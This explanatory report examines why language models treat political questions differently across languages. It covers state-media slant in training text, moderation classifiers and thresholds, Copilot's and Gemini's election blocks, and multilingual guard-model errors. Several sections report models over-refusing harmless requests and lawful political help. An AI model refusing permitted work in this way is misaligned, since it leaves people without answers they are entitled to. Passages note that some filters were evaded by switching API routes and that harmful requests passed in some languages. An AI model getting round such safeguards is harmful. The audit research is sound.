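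If Chinese state media has influenced commercial models, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. To test this, the researchers published their plan in advance, then asked GPT-3.5 questions such as "Is Xi Jinping a dictator?" in both languages, along with similar questions about other leaders, countries and institutions.

In the blind comparison described earlier, nine assistants fluent in Chinese picked the Chinese-prompted answer as more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for the other questions. But the second average combines questions on which most assistants preferred the Chinese-prompted answer with questions on which most preferred the English-prompted one. Language may therefore have affected answers about other countries too, in directions that largely cancelled out.

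The researchers then used LLM judges to test four models on 828 questions about six countries. These are the shares of comparisons about China in which the answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable:

| Model | Share |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |

The larger model from each company had the larger gap. Answers to prompts in Chinese were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea, by varying amounts, but showed no clear pattern for the United States and the United Kingdom. This would make sense if the models had learned the Chinese government's positions on its allies as well as on itself.

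### Real users' questions

People may not ask chatbots whether Xi is a dictator, so the researchers also collected questions that users had written. They took 822 prompts mentioning Xi or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer websites. All four models again gave answers more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

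The researchers estimate that only 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in WildChat concern Chinese politics. In a sample of 98, users asked for information or an opinion in 30% and asked ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay or a text for work, in almost half. If that writing is slanted, it may reach readers who never used the chatbot. WildChat users agreed to share their conversations in return for free access, so they may not be typical of Chinese speakers who use chatbots.

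### Languages largely confined to one country

The comparison is hard to repeat for countries that share a language. Spanish training text, for example, comes from more than twenty countries, so no single government controls most of the news in it. Waight and colleagues therefore chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of an official language. They used that language and English to ask four models about 134 questions per country on its political system, institutions and leaders. LLM judges then picked which of the two answers was more favourable to the country.

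They compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index, which scores countries from 0 to 100. Six of the 37 countries fell into the lowest category: India, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Turkey, Turkmenistan and Vietnam. The less free a country's press, the more likely the models were to describe the country more favourably in its own language than in English. For the countries with the freest press, such as Norway and Estonia, the Claude models treated the two languages about equally, and the GPT models were somewhat less favourable in the local language.

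The researchers repeated the test on a sample of the questions, replacing English with Spanish and then Chinese, to check whether the pattern came from English-language text being more favorable to free countries. The results held, except for Claude Sonnet when Chinese was the comparison language. They also held with other measures of media freedom, including how often governments block political content online.

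The researchers also asked the models about the United States and China in the 37 languages. The answers generally did not follow the same pattern, as they would have if some languages simply produced warmer answers overall, except that the languages of countries with little press freedom produced somewhat warmer answers about China. The link with press freedom was much weaker for questions about individual leaders, especially in the Claude models, which tend to avoid judging politicians.

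Even when a language is spoken mostly in one country, that country's government doesn't control all the text written in it. Vietnamese emigrants, for instance, publish a lot of criticism online, and Afrikaans, which represents South Africa in the study, is the first language of only a minority there. Such cases probably weaken the measured link. English is also an imperfect comparison for India, because many Indian newspapers publish in English.

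The researchers also tested a non-political topic by asking models, in 56 languages, how old a child should be for each dose of a vaccine. The most common answer in every language matched the American schedule. When a country's official age differed from the American one, GPT-4o gave the country's age an estimated 8% of the time if 60% of the language's speakers lived there, and 17% if 98% did. National pride is unlikely to affect the age for a measles vaccine, so this result supports the idea that a country's institutions have more influence on answers in a language that few people use outside that country.

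### Which results are causal

The six studies support different parts of the argument:

| Test | What the researchers changed | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Searching CulturaX | Nothing | State wording is common in Chinese training text about politics |
| Completing phrases | Nothing | Commercial models have probably learned from it |
| Further training of Llama | The training text | State news can make a model's answers more favourable |
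| Chinese and English prompts, including real users' | The prompt language | Language changes the answers, for reasons the test can't identify |
| 37 countries | The prompt language | The gap between languages is larger where the press is less free |

The Llama experiment provides the only causal evidence about the effect of the training text, because the other studies didn't change that text. Comparing Chinese and English prompts is also an experiment, but it tests the effect of the prompt's language. The study of 37 countries varied the language but could not vary press freedom, so the link it found with press freedom is a correlation.

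The direct test would be to train two large commercial models that differ only in whether their training text includes state-influenced material. The researchers could not do this, because companies keep their training methods secret and training many such models costs too much. They name this and their incomplete measure of state-coordinated media as the two main limits of their work. They argue that state control explains the six results together better than any alternative, but accept that each result on its own could have another explanation.

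None of the studies isolates the effect of removing criticism from the training text. The experiment added state news but did not compare a censored corpus with an uncensored one. The link with online censorship across the 37 countries suggests such an effect, but governments that censor the web usually also promote their own news, which could explain the link.

### Other possible explanations

Chinese people may write more warmly about China than foreigners do, without any direction from the state. The Llama experiment suggests that this contributes, since general web pages also made the answers more favourable. But scripted news had a larger effect than other news on similar subjects from newspapers under the same state control, and ordinary patriotism does not obviously explain that difference. However, the experiment matched subjects only approximately, so two articles could share the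 topic "local politics" even if one praised a Party leader and the other reported on road repairs.

Comparing countries gives another reason to doubt national sentiment as the explanation. People in Norway and Estonia are presumably also attached to their countries, yet the models did not favour those countries in Norwegian or Estonian. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that competition between news outlets creates demand for negative stories, which would make text from countries with a free press more critical. Nationalism might still be stronger where the press is less free, partly because of state media. In that case, sentiment and media control are not really separate explanations.

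Bias in the LLM judges is unlikely to explain the Chinese result, because human raters found it too. The researchers also corrected the judges' results using a sample labelled by three people, and the estimates barely changed. The evidence against judge bias is weaker for the 37 countries. GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave similar verdicts on the Claude models' answers, but two judges can share a bias, and the human check covered only the Chinese and English answers. For the Claude models, the link with press freedom was also somewhat weaker when the judge read the answers in the local language rather than in English.

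Poor translation of the questions could produce a difference between languages if, for example, the Chinese word for "dictator" were milder than the English one. But the questions about Joe Biden and other leaders used the same word, so it should have affected those answers as well. It is harder to rule out that the model recalls fewer facts in one language, because this can also make its answers look more favourable to a government.

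Post-training might also contribute. If a company trains its model to discuss governments critically, but mainly in English, the training may carry over only partly to Chinese, leaving more of the original slant in the Chinese answers. The Llama experiment is consistent with this, because Chinese instruction training reduced the effect of state news. The slant would still come from the pre-training corpus, but the gap between languages would depend partly on post-training.

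Post-training is a less convincing explanation for the slant's origin. The researchers suspect that American companies' post-training generally does not favour authoritarian governments. Amayuelas and colleagues also found similar language patterns in models from nine developers. Shared training text could explain this more easily than separate company policies. Chinese developers are an exception because they have legal duties concerning political content. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's answers were more favourable to China than GPT-4o's for 99% of the prompts.

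State-controlled media can influence chatbots without anyone planning it. Margaret Roberts, one of the researchers, told UC San Diego that the findings are not evidence that AI companies wanted to please these governments or that the governments controlled their media with chatbots in mind. Some propagandists may now be targeting chatbots deliberately. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes a NewsGuard editor who argues that state-backed outlets imitating legitimate news often do so mainly to get false claims into AI models.

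### Tests of newer models

The commercial models in the *Nature* paper date from 2023 and 2024, and much more capable ones have replaced them. On their project website, Waight and colleagues repeat three of the studies with the newest models at the time of publication: the phrase completions, the comparison of Chinese and English answers about China, and the comparison of 37 countries. UC San Diego reports that the results hold.

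The new percentages for China, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro's 59%, cannot be compared directly with those from the original test, because the researchers changed how they treat refusals.

The replication makes it unlikely that the gap was limited to a few old models. It adds less evidence about the cause, because the studies repeated on the website do not include the Llama experiment.

### Changing the corpus

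Developers could remove state-coordinated media before training, but blocking government and news sites would miss most of it, since 88% of the matching documents in CulturaX came from other sites. Searching for copied text would catch more, but it would also remove critical articles that quote official statements, and the model would learn less about what the government claims.

Filtering would not remove the whole slant either, and it cannot restore criticism that censors have removed. The general web pages in the Llama experiment had already passed a stricter filter than the one used to count matches, yet they still made the answers somewhat more favourable to China's government.

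A developer could keep the text but label its origin. Each matching document would carry a note saying that it contains wording from a government script, even if it comes from a machinery company's website. The model might then learn to write "the Chinese government describes the system as a democracy" instead of stating that the system is a democracy. This would address the researchers' concern that models separate claims from their source and make propaganda look objective. The researchers did not test whether labelling works.

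Balancing the training text means changing how much of each kind the model is trained on. Suppose 240 of 1,000 Chinese documents about Party leaders contain state wording. To reduce the share from 24% to 12%, a developer could drop 136 of the 240 or add 1,000 documents from other sources. For Chinese, these could come from newspapers in Taiwan or Chinese-language media abroad, though the developer might have to pay for access. For Turkmen, there may not be enough independent text to add. Translating articles from other languages would help, but would also bring in the slant of their original publishers.

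Any of these changes is easier to make before training than after. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers can't easily undo the influence of particular training text without making the model worse. They urge companies to examine more carefully what their training text contains in each language. In UC San Diego's article, Solomon Messing, another of the researchers, calls for more openness about training data. Without it, outsiders can't check whether a company has filtered or balanced its data.

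A company could also close the gap without changing the corpus by secretly translating Chinese questions into English and the replies back into Chinese. Waight and colleagues warn that this would remove the visible difference but not its cause. In the Llama experiment, state text affected English answers too, so some of the slant could remain, and comparing answers in the two languages would no longer reveal it.

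## Cause: moderation classifiers and refusal training

A model that recalled the same facts in every language and learned from unslanted text could still leave some users without an answer, because the company's software might block their questions or the model might have learned to refuse them. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, call the block "active" moderation, because the company adds a layer on top of the model, and call changes to the model itself "passive" moderation. Users may see a similar apology either way, but a company can alter a block without changing the model, whereas changing what the model refuses usually takes further training.

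### From a score to a block

Many recent moderation classifiers are language models trained to label prompts. Meta's Llama Guard classifiers, for example, begin their output with "safe" or "unsafe". The probability of "unsafe" can then serve as a score. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) scored prompts from Taiwan this way. A company that uses the classifier sets a threshold, and its software blocks any prompt that scores higher.

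Suppose that a classifier's scores for each type of question follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. Harmless political questions average 0.3 in English and 0.4 in language L. Harmful ones, such as requests for threats against election officials, average 0.7 in English and 0.65 in L. If the threshold is 0.5, a harmless English question must score two standard deviations above average before the software blocks it:

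(0.5 − 0.3) ÷ 0.1 = 2

Only 2.3% of a normal distribution lies more than two standard deviations above the average. In language L, the threshold is just one standard deviation above the average, and 15.9% of harmless questions exceed it.

| | English | L |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless questions blocked, threshold 0.5 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Harmful questions let through, threshold 0.5 | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| Harmless questions blocked, threshold 0.6 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
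| Harmful questions let through, threshold 0.6 | 15.9% | 30.9% |

The company could keep the English threshold at 0.5 and raise the threshold for L to 0.6. The classifier would then block 2.3% of harmless questions in both languages, but it would let through 30.9% of harmful questions in L, up from 6.7%.

This happens because the harmless and harmful scores overlap more in L. Their averages are 4 standard deviations apart in English but only 2.5 in L. If harmful questions in L averaged 0.8, all scores in L would be 0.1 higher than in English, and a threshold of 0.6 would give L the same error rates as English. Engineers call a uniform shift like this a calibration problem, and greater overlap a discrimination problem. They often measure discrimination by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful question scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no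 better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In this example, the AUC is 0.998 in English and 0.96 in L.

Even if a classifier is fairly accurate, most of the questions it blocks can be harmless, because harmful questions are rare. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 political questions are harmful. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier blocks 93 harmful questions and 1,571 harmless ones in L, so 94% of the blocks are mistakes. In English it blocks 98 harmful questions and 225 harmless ones.

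### Copilot's block on election questions

Early in 2024, the research organisation AI Forensics and the Dutch broadcaster Nieuwsuur found that chatbots would help plan dishonest campaigns for that year's European elections. Asked how to discourage Dutch people from voting, Microsoft's Copilot proposed false slogans such as "the EU wants to ban our cheese". Google and Microsoft responded by blocking election questions. In July 2024, *Chatbots*, by Romano, Stanusch and colleagues, tested how consistently the blocks worked.

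They wrote 50 questions about the European elections and 50 about the American ones, translated them from English into nine other languages, and put every version to Copilot twice from Dutch internet addresses. Native speakers checked the machine translations. Copilot blocked about half of the questions overall, but the rate varied enormously by language:

| Language | EU election questions blocked | US election questions blocked |
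|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 96% |
| Polish | 80% | 68% |
| Italian | 74% | about 50% |
| French | 72% | 74% |
| Spanish | 58% | about 50% |
| German | 28% | about 20% |
| Romanian | under 30% | 64% |
| Swedish | under 30% | about 50% |
| Greek | under 30% | about 20% |

Dutch was also under 30% for the European elections.

The results for Romanian show that Copilot's block was not simply weak in some languages and strong in others, because it stopped more than twice as many questions about the American election as about the European one. Small changes in wording mattered too. In a separate test in five languages, Copilot blocked 81% of questions that mentioned the "European parliamentary" elections and 62% of the same questions with "Euro" elections. This suggests that the block depended partly on particular phrases. (The published list of German phrases for the European elections is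 in English, so the German results of this test are doubtful.)

When Copilot blocked a question, a fixed message appeared in a different part of the web page's code from the usual answers. Romano and colleagues take this as a sign that a separate layer had stopped the answer. Something similar evidently overwrote Alice's reply about Bucha.

Google's block stopped Gemini from answering 98 of 100 questions across five languages on its website. The two exceptions were German requests for election news, which Gemini answered mostly with irrelevant links to YouTube Music. In April, the website refused ten English prompts about the European elections, but when the researchers later sent the same prompts to three Gemini models through the API, the models blocked none of them. Google had evidently added the block only to the website, so an audit through the API would have missed it.

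Romano and colleagues see the low block rates as the problem. In an earlier test, about a third of Copilot's answers to election questions contained factual errors, and a block protects users from those. But if the standard is equal access to answers, English speakers were the worst off. Copilot blocked nine in ten English questions about the European elections, including basic ones such as how often the elections take place. Microsoft could have treated the languages equally by extending the block to all of them or by removing it in English. The audit measured how often Copilot blocked questions but not the quality of its answers, so it can't show which option would have served voters better.

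European law gives companies little guidance on this choice. Stanusch and colleagues point out that the Digital Services Act defines content moderation in terms of material that users provide, and that the AI Act does not address it.

The researchers report that Microsoft added Copilot's block in May 2024, about two months before they tested it. Their percentages don't show how Copilot or Gemini treats election questions now, and the classifiers available to developers have also changed a great deal since then.

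### Error rates of newer classifiers

Developers have since released classifiers, often called guard models, that interpret the whole prompt and cover many more languages. According to their developers, PolyGuard covers 17 languages and Qwen3Guard covers 119. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes another guard model, which the company Astroware AI trained in 46 languages and released in two sizes. Astroware tested both sizes on PolyGuardPrompts, a set of translated prompts and real conversations in 17 languages. Each table cell gives the smaller version's result first.

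| Language | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% / 16.1% | 0.3% / 0.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% / 17.6% | 1.4% / 1.9% |
| Arabic | 22.9% / 17.8% | 2.0% / 2.6% |
| Ten other European languages | 16.2% / 12.7% | 1.0% / 1.3% |
| Hindi | 68.5% / 60.7% | 5.8% / 9.3% |
| Thai | 62.7% / 52.6% | 8.7% / 12.0% |

Astroware writes that false alarms are well above the English rate in every other language group, but its 4.3% English rate for the smaller version comes from different tests. On this test, the classifier flags harmless prompts about as often in Arabic and Chinese as in English, less often in the European languages, and more often in Hindi and Thai. Astroware labels Hindi "Indic" and Thai "Southeast Asian", but the test contains only one language from each group, so the results may not apply to Bengali or Vietnamese.

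The classifier also misses more harmful prompts in Hindi and Thai than in English. Raising the threshold for these languages would cause fewer false alarms but more misses, as in the invented example.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that false alarms and misses often have the same cause: classifiers judge a message by its words instead of by what the message does. They tested five systems on hate speech in 11 languages. The harmless examples resembled hate speech on the surface, for instance by quoting an insult in order to condemn it, and the harmful ones expressed hatred without slurs or open insults. These are some of the results, with the share of harmless examples flagged followed by the share of harmful ones missed:

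| System | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 52.7% / 60.7% | 4.3% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Qwen3Guard, larger version | 26.2% / 8.6% | 28.7% / 63.4% | 19.9% / 77.1% |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% / 0.7% | 69.0% / 15.9% | 56.7% / 40.0% |

The keyword list flags nothing in the Hindi test because its Hindi entries are in the Devanagari script, while the test uses Latin letters, which many people use to write Hindi online. The two guard models flag fewer harmless examples in Hindi than in any other language tested, but they also miss more harmful ones. An auditor who measured only false alarms would therefore wrongly conclude that all three systems treat Hindi speakers best.

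PolyGuard misses far more hate speech in Arabic than in English. Its miss rates differ by 39.3 percentage points between the best and worst languages, whereas Sabadin and colleagues calculate that a system treating all 11 languages alike would show a gap of 12.7 points on this test by chance. PolyGuard also has its highest rate of false alarms in Arabic, but its differences in false alarms could be due to chance, since they span 12.3 points and the gap expected by chance is about 12.6.

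Such gaps arise because, when many languages are tested, the worst will score badly by chance even if the system treats them all equally. If ten languages each have 100 examples and a true error rate of 10%, the expected difference between the highest and lowest measured error rates is 9.2 percentage points. With 400 examples in each language, it falls to 4.6.

Better classifiers did not help every language. Averaged over nine of the languages, the AUC rose from 0.65 for a small version of Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the larger version and for PolyGuard. In Arabic and Hindi, the AUC stayed between 0.54 and 0.59, so the gap between languages grew.

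The test may make the guard models look worse than they are at their normal job of judging requests to a chatbot. It also contains no ordinary political questions. All three researchers have roles at a company that develops tools to detect harmful behaviour, so they have a commercial interest in arguing that classifiers should assess more than vocabulary.

### Why errors differ between languages

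A shortage of training examples is the most obvious explanation for why classifiers perform worse in some languages, and there is evidence to support it. *IndicGuard* (Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier trained on about 25,000 examples in each of ten Indian languages, along with English. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its flags that were correct with the share of harmful prompts it caught, was 0.891 for English prompts and averaged 0.879 in the Indian languages. The gap for replies was similarly small. In six languages left out of training, F1 ranged from 0.753 in Konkani to 0.839 in Nepali.

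F1 can hide how often a classifier flags harmless prompts, which is the error that matters most to people with harmless questions. On a balanced test, a classifier that flags 20% of harmless prompts and misses 10% of harmful ones gets the same score, on the version of F1 used here, as one that flags 10% and misses 20%. The test prompts went through the same machine translation as the training prompts, so the scores may be lower on text that Indians actually write. Still, Hindi scored 0.887, which suggests that the false alarms in HaloGuard's Hindi results are not due to any inherent difficulty of the language.

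The share of harmful examples in the training data can't fully explain why a classifier does worse in some languages. Astroware attributes its poor results in Hindi and Thai partly to the small shares for those language groups, 28.7% and 30.1%. But the shares were even smaller for the European languages (26.7%) and for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25.4%), where the classifier did much better.

Translated training data can lead a classifier to associate non-Latin scripts with harm. This happened with an early version of HaloGuard, for which Astroware translated only the harmful examples. The classifier flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near certainty. Astroware then translated harmless examples as well, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

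The translations may also be mislabeled. When Astroware used language models as translators, one refused in Swahili, and an English phrase filter did not catch the refusal, so it entered the data as a translated prompt. Automatic checkers can also reject accurate translations. In a trial with Amharic, one rejected 29 of 30 translations that other checks, including manual review, found accurate. If a developer discarded those 29, the classifier would have fewer harmful examples to learn from in Amharic.

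Classifiers that rely on keywords make errors in every language, but the number of errors depends on which words they have learned. In the test by Sabadin and colleagues, the keyword list caught hate speech mainly through words such as "gay" and "black", which also caused many of its false alarms. Adding common words to the English list reduced misses from 60.7% to 45.7% but raised false alarms from 52.7% to 70.2%. The same problem occurs with political questions. A recruiter for a banned party, a journalist and a student writing an essay all use the party's name, so a classifier that treats the name as a warning sign will stop all three.

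A classifier can also interpret a question correctly but apply a policy that doesn't suit the user's country. Chu and colleagues, who work for the Taiwanese company Chunghwa Telecom, tested guard models on 532 harmless and 133 harmful prompts from Taiwan. In strict mode, which treats "controversial" prompts as unsafe, Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 21 of the harmless prompts, 18 of them about politics. One was a request for a neutral statement, in the voice of Taiwan's president, about the war in Ukraine and what it meant for Taiwan.

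That request might be sensitive in mainland China, but Chu and colleagues consider it normal political discussion in Taiwan. Qwen3Guard comes from a Chinese developer, and what it labels controversial may reflect conditions in mainland China. The test can't show this directly, and it would be less striking that most of the false alarms were political if most of the 532 harmless prompts were too.

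People in Taiwan, Singapore and mainland China all use Mandarin, so labelling a classifier's errors by language alone would miss regional differences. Chu and colleagues note that prompts about same-sex marriage might need different labels in Taiwan and Singapore. Ordinary words can also differ in meaning. For example, *xífù* usually means "daughter-in-law" in Taiwan but often "wife" elsewhere.

Local slang causes classifiers to miss harmful prompts as well as flag harmless ones. Llama Guard missed 58 of the 133 harmful prompts from Taiwan, and about 69% of those used a style of mock question common on Taiwanese forums. Taiwanese readers see these questions as insults, but someone who reads them literally may take them as requests for information.

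### Refusals that models learn

A model's own refusals can be wrong in the same two ways as a classifier's blocks, but the company may have no threshold to adjust. Refusals depend on post-training, which may carry over unevenly from English to other languages.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) measured both errors on two sets of prompts, one in 60 languages and the other in 44. Its harmless requests are harmful ones with the dangerous part replaced by something innocent. The table shows averages across languages, with the 60-language result first.

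| Model | Harmless requests refused | Translated harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 31.8% / 45.1% | 0.4% / 0.5% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 25.1% / 29.6% | 1.9% / 2.8% |
| Apertus 8B, 2025 version | 10.2% / 12.2% | 10.1% / 10.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% / 12.8% | 5.3% / 5.6% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 4.6% / 6.1% | 13.7% / 10.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 3.5% / 17.0% | 0.4% / 0.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2% / 7.5% | 4.2% / 3.2% |

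The newer Apertus model answers far fewer harmful requests than the older one, but it refuses more than twice as many harmless ones. This looks like the trade-off from lowering the threshold for refusal, although the two versions may differ in other ways. The trade-off varies between models. Qwen3.5 answers harmful requests as rarely as GPT-OSS does, yet on the 60-language test it refuses about a ninth as many harmless ones.

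The over-refusal rates may be overstated, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked. Some thought a request remained harmful even after the change. If the same agreement rate held for the whole collection, about 35% of the supposedly harmless requests would be debatable, which is more than the share GPT-OSS refused in the 60-language test. In the extreme case, all of those refusals could be defensible.

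Averages also don't show which speakers face more refusals. GPT-4o refused few of the medical questions in the test described earlier, and nearly all of those refusals were in Swahili or Zulu. Political questions may produce a different pattern.

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models in 12 South Asian languages, using prompts that included political and religious topics. Native speakers translated 500 English prompts, 125 of them harmless controls, into each language. The paper reports that some models refused too many harmless prompts in languages with less training text, and were too quick to avoid sensitive political topics. Models refused 18.4% of all prompts, but this rate does not measure over-refusal because it includes many prompts that they should have refused.

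An LLM judge labelled each reply as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal, and only 12.8% of prompts received the same label in all 12 languages. This figure can be low even when most labels agree, because a single different label out of 12 counts as disagreement. For example, if each reply independently had an 84% chance of getting the prompt's usual label, all 12 would match only about 12% of the time. The researchers also limited replies to 200 tokens, which probably cut off more answers in some languages than in others.

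Some models refuse harmful requests least reliably in English. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 combinations of model and sampling settings in ten languages, and 22 failed most often in English. Grok models answered harmful requests 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali, while OpenAI's GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

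The 22 combinations come from far fewer models, because the researchers ran most models with four settings. On another set of prompts, 22 of 53 combinations again did worst in English, but more of them used GPT models and fewer used Grok models. The language with the weakest safeguards therefore seems to depend on the prompts as well as the developer. All the requests were harmful, so the test can't show whether Grok's greater caution in Bengali extends to harmless political questions.

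Zhang and colleagues also found that models refusing one type of harmful request generally refused others, which suggests a shared mechanism. If so, training a model to refuse weapons requests in Thai could also make it more reluctant to discuss protests in Thai, unless the training includes harmless political questions.

Neuwinger and colleagues trained models on harmful and harmless requests in many languages. They report that this reduced over-refusal and made the models better at refusing harmful requests in languages other than English. But they built their training and test prompts by the same method, so the benefit may be smaller for questions that people write themselves.

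### Thresholds, local data and translation

Setting a separate threshold for each language is the easiest remedy, and it works well if scores in one language are simply higher than in another. It would help little with a toxicity classifier that Sabadin and colleagues tested, even though the classifier's scores differed greatly between French and Portuguese. A typical harmless example scored 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, and with the same threshold of 0.5, the classifier missed 54.3% of the hate speech in French and 24.6% in Portuguese. Its AUC was only 0.53 in French and 0.62 in Portuguese, which means it could barely tell harmful examples from harmless ones in either language, so new thresholds would mostly trade missed hate speech for false alarms.

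Choosing a threshold also requires a judgement about how bad each error is. In the invented example, suppose that one question in 100 is harmful, and the company considers letting a harmful question through 20 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. It would then want to minimise

total cost = harmless questions blocked + 20 × harmful questions let through

Even with the best threshold for each language, about 0.54 for English and 0.59 for L, the software makes more errors of both kinds in L. It blocks 2.9% of harmless questions and misses 27% of harmful ones in L, compared with 0.8% and 5.5% in English. Reducing this gap without making English worse requires a better classifier for L.

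A company also needs enough labelled examples in each language to check whether its thresholds are fair. Sabadin and colleagues estimate that if the typical error rate is 10%, it takes about 200 examples per language to detect one language whose rate is 10 points worse, and about 800 to detect a 5-point difference. The company would need that many harmless examples and that many harmful ones. It would also have to decide which threshold to apply when someone writes Hindi in Latin letters or mixes it with English.

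Training on local data can directly improve a classifier's ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Chu and colleagues trained Llama Guard further on 16,267 prompts, mostly from Taiwanese users. On their test, the share of harmless prompts it wrongly flagged fell from 2.6% to 0.2%, and the share of harmful prompts it missed fell from 43.6% to 6.0%. A version trained on only 1,078 prompts wrongly flagged 1.7% and missed 2.3%, so a fairly small collection may be enough for a useful improvement. The test and training prompts came from the same sources, and the same project labeled both, so the results are probably better than they would be in everyday use.

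Labels from local annotators can reflect local limits on political speech. Annotators in Taiwan can safely mark a question about the president as harmless, but annotators in a country that punishes criticism of its leader may mark the same kind of question as harmful, either because they agree with the law or because they fear punishment. A developer who wants to protect political discussion could recruit speakers outside the country as well, and give all annotators the same written rule on criticism of governments.

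Another option is to translate each question into English and run the English classifier on the translation. The evidence that this works is indirect. Bramhecha and colleagues obtained similar scores on machine-translated text in 11 languages, which suggests that translation preserves most of what a classifier needs. Zhang and colleagues found that translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how particular prompts fared across languages, although a few severe mistranslations had large effects.

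Translating text into English before classifying it would probably help most in languages where the classifier has very little training data, provided that the translator handles them well. An English classifier could also miss the meaning of a Taiwanese mock question if its slang were translated literally. A translator that softened a threat would make the classifier miss it, and one that turned "protest" into "riot" could cause a false alarm. Translation also leaves the policy unchanged, so if the English classifier flags questions about Taiwan's president, it will flag the translated ones as well.

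For political questions, companies can also rely less on the classifier. Chu and colleagues told their annotators to reserve the "unsafe" label for clear dangers and leave merely controversial prompts to the model. The response then depends more on the model's own training, including any over-refusal it has learned. But unlike a classifier, which can only flag a question or let it through, a model can explain both sides of a dispute or correct a false premise.

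## Telling the causes apart

Auditors can rarely inspect a company's training text or its filters. But they can query the same model through different routes, or change one part of a question at a time, and see whether the difference between its answers in each language changes.

The table lists seven tests of this kind. Each of the four middle columns covers one cause and gives the result to expect if that cause alone produced the gap. A "base" model has been pre-trained but not post-trained.

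| Test | Uneven recall | Slanted training text | Refusals learned in post-training | Outside filter | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web app against API | Gap stays | Gap stays | Gap stays | Gap shrinks if only the app has the filter | The app may search the web or run another version |
| Hosted model against downloaded weights | Gap stays | Gap stays | Gap stays | Gap disappears | The download may be a different version |
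| Base against post-trained model | Both show the gap | Both show the gap | Only the post-trained model refuses | Neither shows it without the filter | A base model continues text and may not answer questions |
| Sensitive against harmless questions | Gap is largest where text is scarce | Gap is largest where governments script the news | Gap is largest near subjects the model learned to refuse | Gap is largest on subjects the filter flags | Censored subjects also have less text |
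| One keyword swapped | Accuracy changes with how well known the name is | Tone changes | Refusals change | Blocks start or stop | The new name may differ in several ways |
| Identical stock replies | Rare | Same slogans in different replies | Similar refusals, varied wording | Same message, word for word | Post-training can teach a fixed reply |
| Models from unrelated developers | Similar gaps | Similar gaps | Different gaps | Different gaps | Developers may obey the same law, or the auditor's translation may be at fault |

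Most real gaps have more than one cause, so a test will often remove only part of the gap.

### Changing the route

Whether a filter applies can depend on the route a request takes to the model. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) describes a test of models on company reports. Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, refused 20 questions as "high risk" when the researchers used Moonshot's own API, but answered all 20 when the same requests reached Moonshot's systems through another company. An auditor who used only the second route would have reported no refusals, much as an API test would have missed Google's block on election questions.

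In March 2025, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues looked for filters by intercepting the data passing between a browser and five Chinese chatbots (*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, 2026). They asked 80 sensitive questions five times each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. The services blocked some questions on arrival, some during the web search and some after the model had begun to answer. In the last case, the browser sometimes received a nearly complete answer that the user never got to read. Four of the services blocked the same questions on arrival very consistently, but blocks on finished answers varied more between attempts, so a filter can still be the cause of a refusal that appears only some of the time.

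Running the downloaded weights removes such filters. *R1dacted* (2025) examined refusals produced by DeepSeek-R1's weights, so the company's servers can't be their only source. In the same study, DeepSeek-V3, a related model that contributed to R1's training, censored 13.4% of 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored. This suggests that much of R1's censorship came from its later training, although choosing prompts that R1 had refused makes V3 look less censored by comparison. V3 has also had post-training, so it is not a base model.

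Outsiders can't make this comparison for closed models. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) calls the boundary between a closed model's own behaviour and outside filtering "empirically opaque".

When the weights are unavailable, stock replies can provide some evidence of the cause. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's API sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer, which suggests a filter. Recurring slogans are weaker evidence, because a model can learn them from news articles and use them in otherwise original replies.

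### Changing the question

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, carried out an unusually clean keyword swap. They wrote requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity, such as organising a petition. Each request had three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government, which were Chinese, foreign or invented. These are the refusal rates for the English requests:

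| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The invented places show that the models didn't refuse simply because a request named a city. General caution about petitions can't explain the difference either, since the activity stayed the same. But the American models also refused more often when the request concerned China, so Chinese regulation can't be the only reason for such a pattern.

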